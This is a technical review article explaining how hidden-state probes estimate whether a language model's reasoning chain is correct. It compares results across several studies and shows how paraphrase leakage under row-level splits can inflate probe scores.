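# Can hidden-state probes predict whether a language model's reasoning chain is correct, and how much of that signal survives cross-paraphrase splits?

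## What does a hidden-state probe read, and what counts as a correct reasoning chain?

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that takes some of the numbers a language model computes while processing text and estimates a property of that text, in this case correctness. Many current models write out a reasoning chain, the text of one attempt at a question, before they give a final answer. A probe might flag the chains that have gone wrong without anyone having to know the right answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used a probe to stop a model once an answer looked right, which cut the number of generated tokens by up to 24% without reducing accuracy.

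A probe can also score well without detecting correct reasoning. If the training data contain a question and the test data contain a rewording of it, the similarity alone may be enough to predict the outcome. The value of a probing result therefore depends on how much of the score remains when researchers keep rewordings of test questions out of the training data.

### Hidden states, layers and positions

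A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each position, which token comes next. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, along with the result of a further computation on that vector alone. The model uses the vector that leaves the top layer to compute its probabilities for the next token. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer.

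*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) used a model with 32 layers, which produces 33 hidden states per token, one from the initial lookup and one from each layer. Each hidden state is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so a chain of 1,000 tokens produces about 135 million numbers. Most probes read a tiny part of this, often a single vector.

Because the model works from left to right, a hidden state depends only on the text up to and including its token. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that, for a given model, the hidden states are a deterministic function of the text so far, so no probe on them can beat an ideal predictor that has only the text. The states offer the same information after the model has processed it, perhaps in a form from which a very simple classifier can extract what would otherwise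 take substantial mathematical work.

### The logistic probe

The simplest probe turns one hidden state *h* into a probability *p*:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid then maps w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1. For example, with a hidden state of just two numbers, h = (2, −1), weights w = (0.5, 1) and b = 0.3, the sum is 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3 and p is about 0.57. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it.

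To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions, stores the chosen hidden state for each chain, and labels each chain *y* = 1 if correct and *y* = 0 if wrong. An optimiser adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], a loss that rises steeply as the probe assigns more probability to the wrong label. The language model's weights do not change. For labels with more than two values, softmax replaces the sigmoid, as in *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025).

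A probe with 4,096 weights and perhaps a thousand training examples can fit chance patterns in the data. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does in its layer-by-layer logistic probes. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tested whether a somewhat larger classifier was simply memorising its training data. It reached 86.4% accuracy on that data with the real labels but only 62.5% with randomly shuffled labels, so its capacity to memorise could not alone explain the fit.

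Some probes add a hidden layer between the model's hidden state and the sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues searched over such networks, ranked them by validation accuracy, and chose the smallest of the ten best. In many cases the chosen network had a hidden size of zero, which makes it the logistic probe described above. The correctness signal therefore seems to be mostly linear in the hidden state.

### AUROC, accuracy and calibration

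Suppose a probe has scored five chains.

| Chain | Outcome | Score | Score halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B | correct | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| C | correct | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| D | wrong | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| E | wrong | 0.2 | 0.10 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct chain scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Three correct and two wrong chains make six pairs. The correct chain scores higher in every pair except C against D, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A probe that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The two chains in a pair can answer different questions, so a correct chain on an easy problem may be compared with a wrong chain on a hard one.

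Accuracy needs a cutoff. If scores of 0.5 and above count as "correct", the probe is right about A, B and E, so its accuracy is 60%. Halving every score doesn't change the order of the chains, so the AUROC stays the same, but every chain falls below the cutoff and accuracy drops to 40%. Azaria and Mitchell had a similar problem with sentences that a model had generated itself. Their classifier for the model's 28th layer had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64% at a cutoff of 0.5, because the classifiers scored too many sentences as true. When they set the cutoff on a separate part of the data (it came out near 0.88), accuracy on the rest was 71%. Accuracy can also make a probe look better than it is when one outcome dominates. If 90% of chains are correct, a rule that labels every chain "correct" is 90% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

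Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the chains scoring about 0.7 are correct. In the table, 60% of the chains are correct. The original scores average 0.56, which is close, while the halved scores average 0.28, which is far too low. Five chains are far too few to judge calibration properly, however. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured calibration in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* with the expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into ten bins of equal size, took the gap in each bin between predicted probability and observed frequency, and averaged the gaps. They also reported the Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. Lower Brier scores are better, and a constant prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25.

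A predictor that they trained only on trivia questions ranked arithmetic questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was a mediocre 0.194. After they added arithmetic and other tasks to the training data, the AUROC rose a little, to 0.987, while the Brier score fell to 0.042. A common way to fix poor calibration is temperature scaling, which Subhnil and colleagues used on their probe. It divides the value inside the sigmoid by one constant fitted on held-out data. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same.

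### Which layer, which token

Theory gives little guidance on which layer to probe. Layers near the input mostly process the words themselves, and the last layers mostly choose the next token, so researchers tend to expect the best signal somewhere in between. In practice, they train one probe per layer and keep the best one. *LUMOS* (2026) picks the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set, and Subhnil and colleagues chose layers 23 and 24 in a similar way. Researchers have to choose the layer using data outside the final test, because the best of 33 noisy scores will slightly overstate the probe's accuracy.

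The best layer to probe can vary with the data and the model. In experiments with OPT-6.7b, an early open model, Azaria and Mitchell found that layer 20 worked best for statements from their dataset and layer 28 for sentences the model had generated, but they did not explain the difference. With LLaMA-2-7b, the middle layer worked best.

The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared probes at several token positions in questions and their short generated answers. These positions included the tokens that state the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. On a set of maths questions with Mistral-7b-instruct, the AUROC was 0.72 at the end of the question, 0.74 at the last generated token and 0.92 at the answer tokens. The gain was smaller with Llama-3-8b-instruct on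 trivia questions, where the AUROC was 0.81 at the last generated token and 0.83 at the answer tokens.

The hidden state at the end of the question is computed before the model begins its reasoning chain. If the model makes ten attempts at one question, a probe on that state gives all ten the same score, whether or not they are correct. Such a probe can estimate the model's chance of success on the question, but it can't predict which attempts will succeed.

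For long chains, Zhang and colleagues read the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each segment of reasoning that ends in an answer. Subhnil and colleagues report that in about half of their chains, they meant to read the final step but read a position in an earlier one.

### Probes that read many steps

A logistic probe on one vector ignores everything the other vectors contain, and a chain of thousands of tokens may hold its decisive moment anywhere. Subhnil and colleagues therefore split each chain into steps of at least 400 tokens, took hidden states for each step, and fed the sequence to a small transformer, the type of network that language models themselves use. At step *t* their probe outputs

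c_t = sigmoid(g(h_1, …, h_t))

where *g* is the trained transformer. It can weigh one step against another, or respond to a change between steps, which a weighted sum over a single state cannot do. For training, they copied the outcome of the whole chain to every one of its steps.

Whether a more complex probe works better depends on what it is meant to predict. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict a model's final answer from the middle of its reasoning chain. Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance, while attention probes, which learn how heavily to weight each token, succeeded. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried to predict the importance of individual steps, and small transformers did worse than simpler probes and took more compute to train. Neither paper's target was correctness, so the results apply to it only by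 analogy. Results from complex probes are also harder to interpret. A transformer over steps can compute features itself, such as the number of steps, and the more a probe can compute, the less its success tells us about what the model had already computed.

A successful linear probe shows that the information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test for use by intervening on the states. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied the hidden state of a single token from a reasoning chain into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. This often produced the right answer, even when the original chain had ended in a wrong one. A hidden state can therefore contain the solution even when the chain fails to reach it, but this is different from containing a signal that the chain is failing.

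### Four things called correctness

Take this question: a ticket costs 12 dollars, a family buys five and has a voucher for 10 dollars off the total, so how much do they pay? The answer is 50. Suppose that a model writes the three steps below, ends with 50, and that a researcher also has it start afresh from the end of each step, ten times over. (The counts are invented.)

| Step | Valid? | Answer so far | New continuations that reach 50 |
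|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Five tickets cost 5 × 12 = 50. | no | none | 4 of 10 |
| 2. With the voucher, 50 − 10 = 40, so they pay 40. | yes, given step 1 | 40, wrong | 3 of 10 |
| 3. Wait, the price already includes the voucher, so they pay 50. | no | 50, right | 10 of 10 |

One label counts a chain as correct if its final answer is right, even if it got there by two mistakes that cancel. Standard hidden-state probes train on this label, according to Subhnil and colleagues, and an unqualified "correct chain" means a chain with a right final answer. The label is easy to assign, since a program can compare the answer with a key. How often a chain with a right answer contains a wrong step depends heavily on the problems. *ProcessBench* (2024) reports that among solutions with right answers, annotators found an erroneous step in 3.5% on its easiest set of maths problems and in 51.8% on Omni-MATH,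 its hardest. Many such errors do no harm, though. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 chains that had a right answer and some reasoning error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it; in seven, it concerned a side claim; and in another seven, it was a calculation slip that did not affect the conclusion. Only two chains lacked a valid argument for their answer.

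*An intermediate answer is right.* Zhang and colleagues used this label. They cut chains at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then had another language model extract and judge the answer in each piece. One chain can therefore supply many training examples, some positive and some negative. The ticket chain, for example, contains a wrong answer, 40, and then a right one.

*A single step is valid.* Work on process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, often labels each step this way. The label becomes ambiguous after the first mistake, as in step 2, which subtracts correctly from a wrong total. For this reason, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) labels only the position of the first error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a convention that counts every step after the first error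 as wrong, including step 2.

A step can be labeled correct if a continuation from that point would probably succeed. To estimate this, the researcher samples *K* continuations and counts how many reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the two usual labels. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, which is 0.3 after step 2 of the ticket chain. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation does, so all three steps in the ticket chain get a 1, including the two false ones.

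The label for likely success often stands in for step validity because sampling is cheaper than human judgement, but it is a poor substitute. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the problem to mistakes by the model that writes the continuations, which can make a valid step look bad merely because the rest of the problem is hard. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) objects to soft labels because a step's validity should be a fixed fact, and recommends hard labels when sampling is unavoidable. Hard labels avoid penalizing valid steps on hard problems, but they also accept wrong steps that happen to lead to a right answer, as the ticket chain shows. Small samples add noise. With eight continuations and a true success rate of one half, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.18, so *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the label as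 a count rather than as a known probability.

The chance of success is still a legitimate quantity to measure, and it is closely related to the final-answer label. Subhnil and colleagues labeled every step with the chain's final outcome, and they prove that the best possible probe for such labels outputs the expected outcome given the hidden states so far. This equals the chance of success from that point if the states retain everything in the text that bears on the outcome. The chance of success also distinguishes between chains that end in a wrong answer. Some start from a problem the model almost never solves. Others could still have succeeded at every point the researchers checked. In a third group, the model could have recovered until a particular step, such as one with a sign error, after which hardly any continuation succeeded.

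### Where the method came from

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers developed the idea that a model's internals might show whether it is right, mostly by studying short statements and answers. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. Their largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out questions. They trained the whole model along with the new output, so this was not a probe on a frozen model, and they warned in a footnote that the model might be learning how hard questions are in general. Azaria and Mitchell kept the model frozen. They composed 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, and reached average accuracies of 71% and 83% with two models. The classifier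 was trained only on affirmative sentences, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it failed on negated ones.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered part of that criticism by using simple, carefully built statements and their negations. In larger models, directions fitted to one kind of statement often separated true from false in others. They also found that two probes can classify about equally well but find different directions. For LLaMA-2-13B, they subtracted the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones and added the difference to the states of false statements. This moved the model's TRUE-or-FALSE prediction 85% of the way to its prediction for true statements, compared with 33% for the direction found by logistic regression. Their definition of truth explicitly excluded the correctness of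 answers to questions. Orgad and colleagues studied the correctness of answers that models had generated freely, and found that probes transferred poorly between tasks that require different skills. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites work by Cencerrado and colleagues in which a linear probe at the end of the question predicted success on trivia but had more trouble with mathematics, and responds by probing the hidden states during the reasoning chain.

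## How well do probes predict correctness in reasoning models?

Probes trained on one model's chains and tested on new mathematics questions usually reach an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.9, and occasionally exceed 0.95. Much of the signal is present early in the chain, sometimes before the model generates any text. The scores are hard to compare directly because researchers read the hidden states at different points, and some experiments may have counted chains as wrong only because they hit the length limit.

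### Judging an answer the model has just written

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, probing each intermediate answer in a long chain. They used six open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so anyone can read their hidden states. Five were smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning chains from its R1 model, and the sixth was QwQ-32B. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (a harder American contest) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles). Because each long chain can contain several intermediate answers, 1,000 MATH questions gave 6,259 examples for training a probe on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model they studied most closely. Each example was a piece of reasoning that ended in an answer, and about 77% of those answers were right.

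On new questions, that model's probes had an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. Zhang and colleagues write that every probe scored above 0.7, but their KnowLogic figure is lower. Probes tended to do better on larger models. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored above 0.9 on AIME, but that test had only 104 answers to 25 questions.

The probabilities were mostly well calibrated. The expected calibration error was 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and 0.14 at worst. But a well-calibrated probe can still be bad at catching mistakes, since even a predictor that always gave the overall success rate would be perfectly calibrated. With QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the calibration error was only 0.03 and the accuracy was 83%, but the probe labeled nearly every answer correct, including nearly all the wrong ones.

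Within mathematics, probes ranked chains well on datasets they weren't trained on. A probe trained on R1-Distill-Llama-8B's MATH chains scored 0.83 on GSM8K, where GSM8K's own probe scored 0.82. On AIME it scored 0.76, against 0.80 for AIME's own probe. Its probabilities were much less reliable on the harder AIME questions, with a calibration error of 0.28, compared with 0.03 on MATH. Transfer between logic and mathematics was mixed. The KnowLogic probe scored 0.74 on MATH, but the GSM8K probe scored 0.56 on KnowLogic, barely above chance. For the other models, the gains and losses that Zhang and colleagues report are unreliable because the in-distribution scores used for comparison are identical from table to table, apparently through a copying mistake.

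They also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that writes short chains, and this probe did much worse on MATH. They suggest that training on long chains strengthens the correctness signal. The gap may also reflect the amount of probe training data, because a short chain supplies only one example per question, which left this probe with roughly a sixth as much.

Ordinary models can in fact give very high scores. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a logistic probe on the last token of the complete chain, using 100 questions from a subset of MATH, and tested it on 200 others. Eight of their nine models were ordinary ones prompted to number their steps. These are the five models with a score on the new questions:

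| Model | Cross-validated on the 100 training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning model) | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.918 | 0.724 |

The 0.95 in Yuan and colleagues' abstract is for one small model, and the only reasoning model scored about 0.1 lower. For the remaining four models, including Qwen2.5-72B with the highest score (0.977), they report only cross-validated scores. Cross-validation trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats until each fifth has been used for testing. Yuan and colleagues also used these scores to choose the best layer, which inflates them a little. The 1.5B model's fall from 0.918 to 0.724 is a good reason not to rely on the cross-validated scores.

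With Qwen2.5-3B, the probe easily beat the alternatives. Measuring agreement among five sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.823, and asking the model how confident it was gave 0.674. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 for correct chains and 4.55 for wrong ones.

The labels look odd, however, because Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the questions, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B solved 62%. Yuan and colleagues capped the chains at 512 tokens (1,024 in some runs) and asked for the answer in a fixed format, so some of the chains labeled wrong may have been unfinished or badly formatted. A probe on the last token could detect that a chain breaks off in mid-calculation without detecting whether the mathematics is correct. This is a guess, but it would also help explain why 20 training questions were enough for a cross-validated AUROC of 0.956.

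### Before the answer appears

A probe at the end of a chain can see the finished work. The more surprising results come from probes that cannot.

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) probed the last token of the prompt, the earliest possible point. For each of two ordinary chat models and three sets of mathematics questions, they collected 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. Half of the examples were correct, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They trained a small neural network on each layer and compared it with a surface baseline, a predictor that sees only the text. Their baseline used BERT, an older language model that is good at classifying text.

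| Model and questions | BERT, prompt only (%) | Probe, prompt only (%) | Probe, complete chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AQuA (algebra) | 53.5 | 60.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cn-k12 (school exams) | 66.2 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| Mistral-7B, AQuA | 60.1 | 64.7 | 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 75.9 |
| Mistral-7B, cn-k12 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 71.4 |

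The probe beat BERT every time, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points, but BERT was also well above chance in most rows. A good part of what predicts success is therefore visible in the wording of the question. Afzal and colleagues also appear to have picked the best layers by test accuracy, which favors the probe slightly. With 1,000 test examples, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.5 points, so the smallest gaps may be noise.

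Reading the whole chain didn't improve the probe's accuracy on the Olympiad questions with Llama. It helped a lot for Mistral on AQuA, but almost all of that gain came in the last tenth of the chain, where accuracy rose from 67.4% to 80.2%. BERT also reached 71.8% there. The likely reason, according to Afzal and colleagues, is that when Mistral's answer was wrong, it often added that the question or the answer options must contain a mistake.

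*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* tested probes early in the chains of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on 1,500 MATH questions, half from the easiest two levels and half from the hardest two. At ten points between token 4 and token 512, a logistic probe predicted correctness from the final-layer hidden states of the latest four tokens, compressed to at most 128 numbers. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.84 and its accuracy was 76%. The best baseline using the length so far and the model's uncertainty about the next token reached an AUROC of only 0.59 at token 8.

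The AUROC stayed around 0.8 past token 100 and then declined. According to the paper, it declined because short chains on easy questions drop out of the sample at later reading points, which leaves the hard ones. When the two halves were scored separately, the AUROC rose from 0.77 at token 4 to 0.84 by token 32 for easy questions, and from 0.72 to 0.76 for hard ones.

The length cap is a more serious problem here than in the previous experiments, because reasoning models write long chains. Qwen3-8B got 85.1% of the easy questions and 32.1% of the hard ones right, which makes about 620 wrong chains. But 566 chains were cut off at the 512-token cap, and the paper does not report how unfinished chains were labeled. If most of them counted as wrong, the probe was largely predicting whether the model would finish within 512 tokens rather than whether its reasoning was sound.

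Yuan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.787 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.686 for the DeepSeek reasoning model at the end of the first step. They write that the first step gives 98% of the performance of the complete chain, but that comparison uses a full-chain AUROC of 0.80, measured on 89 chains, rather than the 0.95 they report from 200. They do not explain why the two full-chain scores differ. The first-step score is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.84.

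A surface baseline on the text of the same first step reached only 0.59. Yuan and colleagues call the difference of about 0.20 a "concealment gap" and conclude that the model's hidden states contain information about errors that its text does not show. But their baseline was weak. It weighted each word by how often it occurs and ignored word order, so it lost the structure of any calculation. BERT, a stronger text classifier, came much closer to the probe in experiments by Afzal and colleagues, although on other models and questions. The size of such a gap depends on the text classifier as well as the hidden states.

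Zhang and colleagues tested whether probes could predict if the next intermediate answer in a long chain would be right before the model reached it. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, accuracy was 65% one tenth of the way from the previous answer to the next, 69% at the halfway point, 74% at 95% of the way and 79% at the answer itself. Most of the improvement came right at the start and right at the end. However, about 77% of the answers in the training data were right, so a rule that always predicted "right" would do about as well. The AUROC also rose, which is better evidence that the hidden states contain a real signal. But later in a chain, a prediction made before the next answer usually comes after other answers to the same question, and the consistency of those answers alone could be informative.

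### Following the probe along the chain

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) ran a probe at every token and studied how its score changed from token to token. They tested seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the probe on solutions from ProcessBench, which annotators had checked for errors, and not on the tested models' own chains. For training, the researchers put each problem and solution in a template that ends with the question "Does the assistant's reasoning contain an error?" and used the hidden states of the whole text.

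They then applied the probe to each new prompt and chain. At each token, the probe used the highest value each internal feature had reached so far, because scores from single tokens were noisy, changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. The researchers call the resulting curve of scores a probe trajectory. They described each curve by its average, slope, number of peaks, how often it crossed its own average, and many similar measures. A second classifier, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), used these measures to predict whether the final answer would be wrong.

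Without the second classifier, the probe's final score gave an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K. These are the weakest results of the five studies, which is unsurprising because the probe was trained on other solutions and a different label. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank wrong chains above correct ones. Formatting partly explains R1-Distill-Llama-8B's poor result on GSM8K, because the model often wrote its answers in the wrong form and exact-match scoring counted them as errors.

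Adding the trajectory features raised the AUROC by an average of 20 points on GSM8K and 6 on MATH (on a scale where 100 is perfect). These figures show how well the features can separate correct from incorrect chains under favorable conditions. Chrabąszcz and colleagues split the test set into three parts and, in rotation, trained the random forest on two and tested it on the third, so it learned from labeled chains from the same model and dataset as the chains it was tested on. Someone who deploys a monitor on new kinds of questions has no such labels and should expect a lower score. The paper calls this procedure a "diagnostic upper bound on separability", though it isn't a strict upper bound, because a classifier with more training data might do better.

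Results were more modest on data further from the training data. When the researchers trained the forest on six of the seven subjects in MATH and tested it on the seventh, it beat the plain probe in 38 of 49 cases, by 6.3 points on average. Between MATH and GSM8K, the features brought no gain for the five Qwen and Llama models, but the two Gemma models, which had the weakest plain probes, gained 24 and 57 points on GSM8K. Part of such a gain can be trivial, because reversing a probe's sign can raise its AUROC from 0.31 to 0.69, and a second classifier can learn that reversal from labeled data.

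On mathematics, the forest came close to its best score with only the first 5% of each chain, but the position of the 5% mark is unknown until the chain ends. With cutoffs set by token count instead, the score was still rising at 4,000 tokens. The features also included the probe's curve over the prompt, so the forest had information about the question before the chain began.

### Stopping early, choosing and steering

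Zhang and colleagues tested early stopping with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH. They ran the probe on each chain's intermediate answers in order and accepted the first answer whose predicted probability of being correct was above a threshold. Without early stopping, accuracy was 88.6%. A threshold of 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens at an accuracy of 88.2%, a difference of about two questions in this test set, and a threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping every chain after the same number of answers reached 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a threshold of 0.8, which used about the same number of tokens.

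The saving was measured in a simulation. The researchers cut up chains that the model had already finished and used a second language model to find the answers in them. A live system would have to recognize an answer as it appears. The threshold also depends on calibrated probabilities, and the same model's probes lost their calibration when they moved from MATH to AIME.

A hidden state can predict whether a chain will succeed long before the model can give the answer on demand. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama-3.1-8B at three points in every chain and told it to answer immediately. For each dataset, they chose the two points where the probe had been most accurate, plus the end of the chain. Halfway through, the model got 22 of 100 Olympiad questions and 33 of 100 school questions right, compared with 19 and 24 without any chain. On AQuA, it got 37 right, compared with 38 without a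 chain. Even when 99% of an Olympiad chain was complete, the forced answer matched the eventual one only 57% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to improve the model's answers. Their simplest method was to sample several chains per question and keep the one the probe scored highest. With 12 chains from Qwen2.5-3B, this reached 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one chain was right for 88% of the questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice, at 70% against 72%.

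This is a poor result for a probe with an AUROC of 0.956, but choosing among attempts requires ranking chains for the same question, whereas the AUROC mostly compares chains for different questions. Yuan and colleagues measured the within-question difference for 18 questions that Qwen2.5-3B sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. Wrong chains got higher error scores on average (0.48 against 0.28), a gap of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, that gap would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65. For the reasoning model, correct chains got the higher error scores, but with 14 questions this could easily be chance.

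Their steering test asked whether the model's reasoning depends on the direction that the probe found. The probe's weight vector *w* points towards error, because they labeled wrong chains 1. They scaled it to length 1, written ŵ, and changed the hidden state *h* as the model generated its chain:

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

Setting α = 1 removes the part of the state that lies along the error direction, α = 2 reverses it, and higher values push further in the reverse direction. If the direction controlled the quality of the reasoning, accuracy should have risen. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 53% to 55–56% for α up to 5, then fell to 47% at α = 8. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy started at 60% and never exceeded 64%. Even with 200 questions, the standard error of each accuracy is about 3.5 points, so most of these changes are hard to tell from noise.

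In a further test, the researchers blended hidden states from a correct chain into a new attempt at the same question. An equal blend reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to zero and turned its output into nonsense. Asking the model to revise its work didn't help either. Even when the researchers asked only after answers they knew to be wrong, accuracy rose by just one point.

From these failures Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. They compare the probe to a thermometer, which can detect a fever but can't cure it. The comparison is fair as a description of what they achieved, but "not causal" is a stronger claim than the tests can support:

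- Blending states from two different texts may wreck the output whether or not the error signal matters. The gentler single-token copies in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* often worked.
- A logistic probe's weights may be the wrong direction to push, as Marks and Tegmark's comparison of two probes on true and false statements suggests.
- Subtracting the error direction in the blending experiment raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33% to 47%. All the accuracies for that model are whole fifteenths, so this may be a matter of two questions out of 15, but it is no evidence against a causal role.

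A model could also use the signal for something other than correcting itself, such as deciding whether to recheck a step, but none of the four interventions tested that.

### What the splits kept apart

How much these scores mean also depends on which examples the researchers kept out of training.

| Study | Examples per question | Split behind the main scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Several intermediate answers | Separate test questions |
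| Afzal and colleagues | One chain | 10,000 training and 1,000 test examples |
| *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* | One chain | Random, 80% training and 20% test |
| Yuan and colleagues | One chain | 100 training and 200 separate test questions |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Not stated | Three-part cross-validation on the test set, for the trajectory scores |

If a dataset has one chain per question and lists no question twice, a random split cannot put the same question in both training and test. Zhang and colleagues held out whole questions for the final test. They also set aside a random fifth of the training data to choose the probe's settings, but they do not state whether they kept all the answers from one question on the same side of that split. Separating those answers could have led them to choose worse settings, but it could not have put a test question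 into training. Chrabąszcz and colleagues do not mention grouping by question in their cross-validation.

None of the five studies reports checking whether the training data contained reworded versions of test questions. The risk is clearest with KnowLogic, a set of synthetic puzzles that Zhang and colleagues split at random. Two puzzles with the same structure but different names could have ended up on opposite sides of the split, although the probes' low scores on KnowLogic suggest that any such overlap did not help them much.

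All five studies used open-weight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and nearly all their questions were mathematical, with answers that a program or another model can easily check. In all five, the signal appears early. A score that is already high after four tokens, or before the first one, can hardly reflect a mistake that the model has yet to write. In the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a predictor given only whether each question came from the easy or the hard half would have had an AUROC of about 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the probe. These results leave open whether the hidden states register that a chain is going wrong or mainly that the question is hard.

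## How do paraphrases leak, and what does a grouped split prevent?

The ticket question shows how a rewording can leak. The training data might include "A family has a 10-dollar voucher and buys five tickets at 12 dollars each. What do they pay?" and the test data might include "How much do five 12-dollar tickets cost after a discount of 10 dollars?" A model that solves one version will usually solve the other. If the probe has learned to give high scores to hidden states from the first version, it will usually be right about the second without any information about the reasoning.

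A paraphrase-grouped split prevents this leakage by keeping all wordings of a question together in either the training set or the test set. But it works only if the researcher knows which rows are paraphrases of the same question, and it leaves far fewer independent examples than rows.

### How a probe copies a label

Suppose that the hidden state of a chain is the sum of two parts:

h = u + v

Here *u* is common to all wordings of the question, and *v* depends on the particular wording and chain. The logistic probe's score depends on w·h = w·u + w·v. Training raises w·u for questions whose chains were mostly correct and lowers it for the others. With 4,096 weights and only 200 questions, the probe can do this for each question separately, even if the labels follow no pattern. A new paraphrase of a training question has the same *u*, so as long as w·v is small, its score is close to the scores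 of the other versions of that question. For a question outside the training data, w·u is informative only if the probe has also learned something that correct chains have in common across questions.

Suppose a dataset has 200 questions with five paraphrases each and one chain per paraphrase, and half of the 1,000 chains are correct. A row-level split puts a random 80% of the rows in training. A test row has no sibling in training only if all four of its siblings are also in the test set. The probability of that is about 0.2^4, or 0.0016, so about 99.8% of test rows have at least one sibling in training. If two siblings share a label 90% of the time, a probe that copies a sibling's label is about 90% accurate. Its AUROC is also about 0.9, because it labels 90% of the correct chains and 90% of the incorrect ones accurately. A paraphrase-grouped split puts no siblings of a test row in training,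 so the probe has no label to copy and its accuracy drops to 50%.

The 90% is an assumption, and the true figure depends on the model and the questions. If a model solves a question 95% of the time in any wording, two of its chains get the same correctness label with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.905. If it solves the question half the time, the labels match only half the time, and copying one chain's label to the other is no better than guessing. The risk is greatest in datasets where the model almost always or almost never solves each question.

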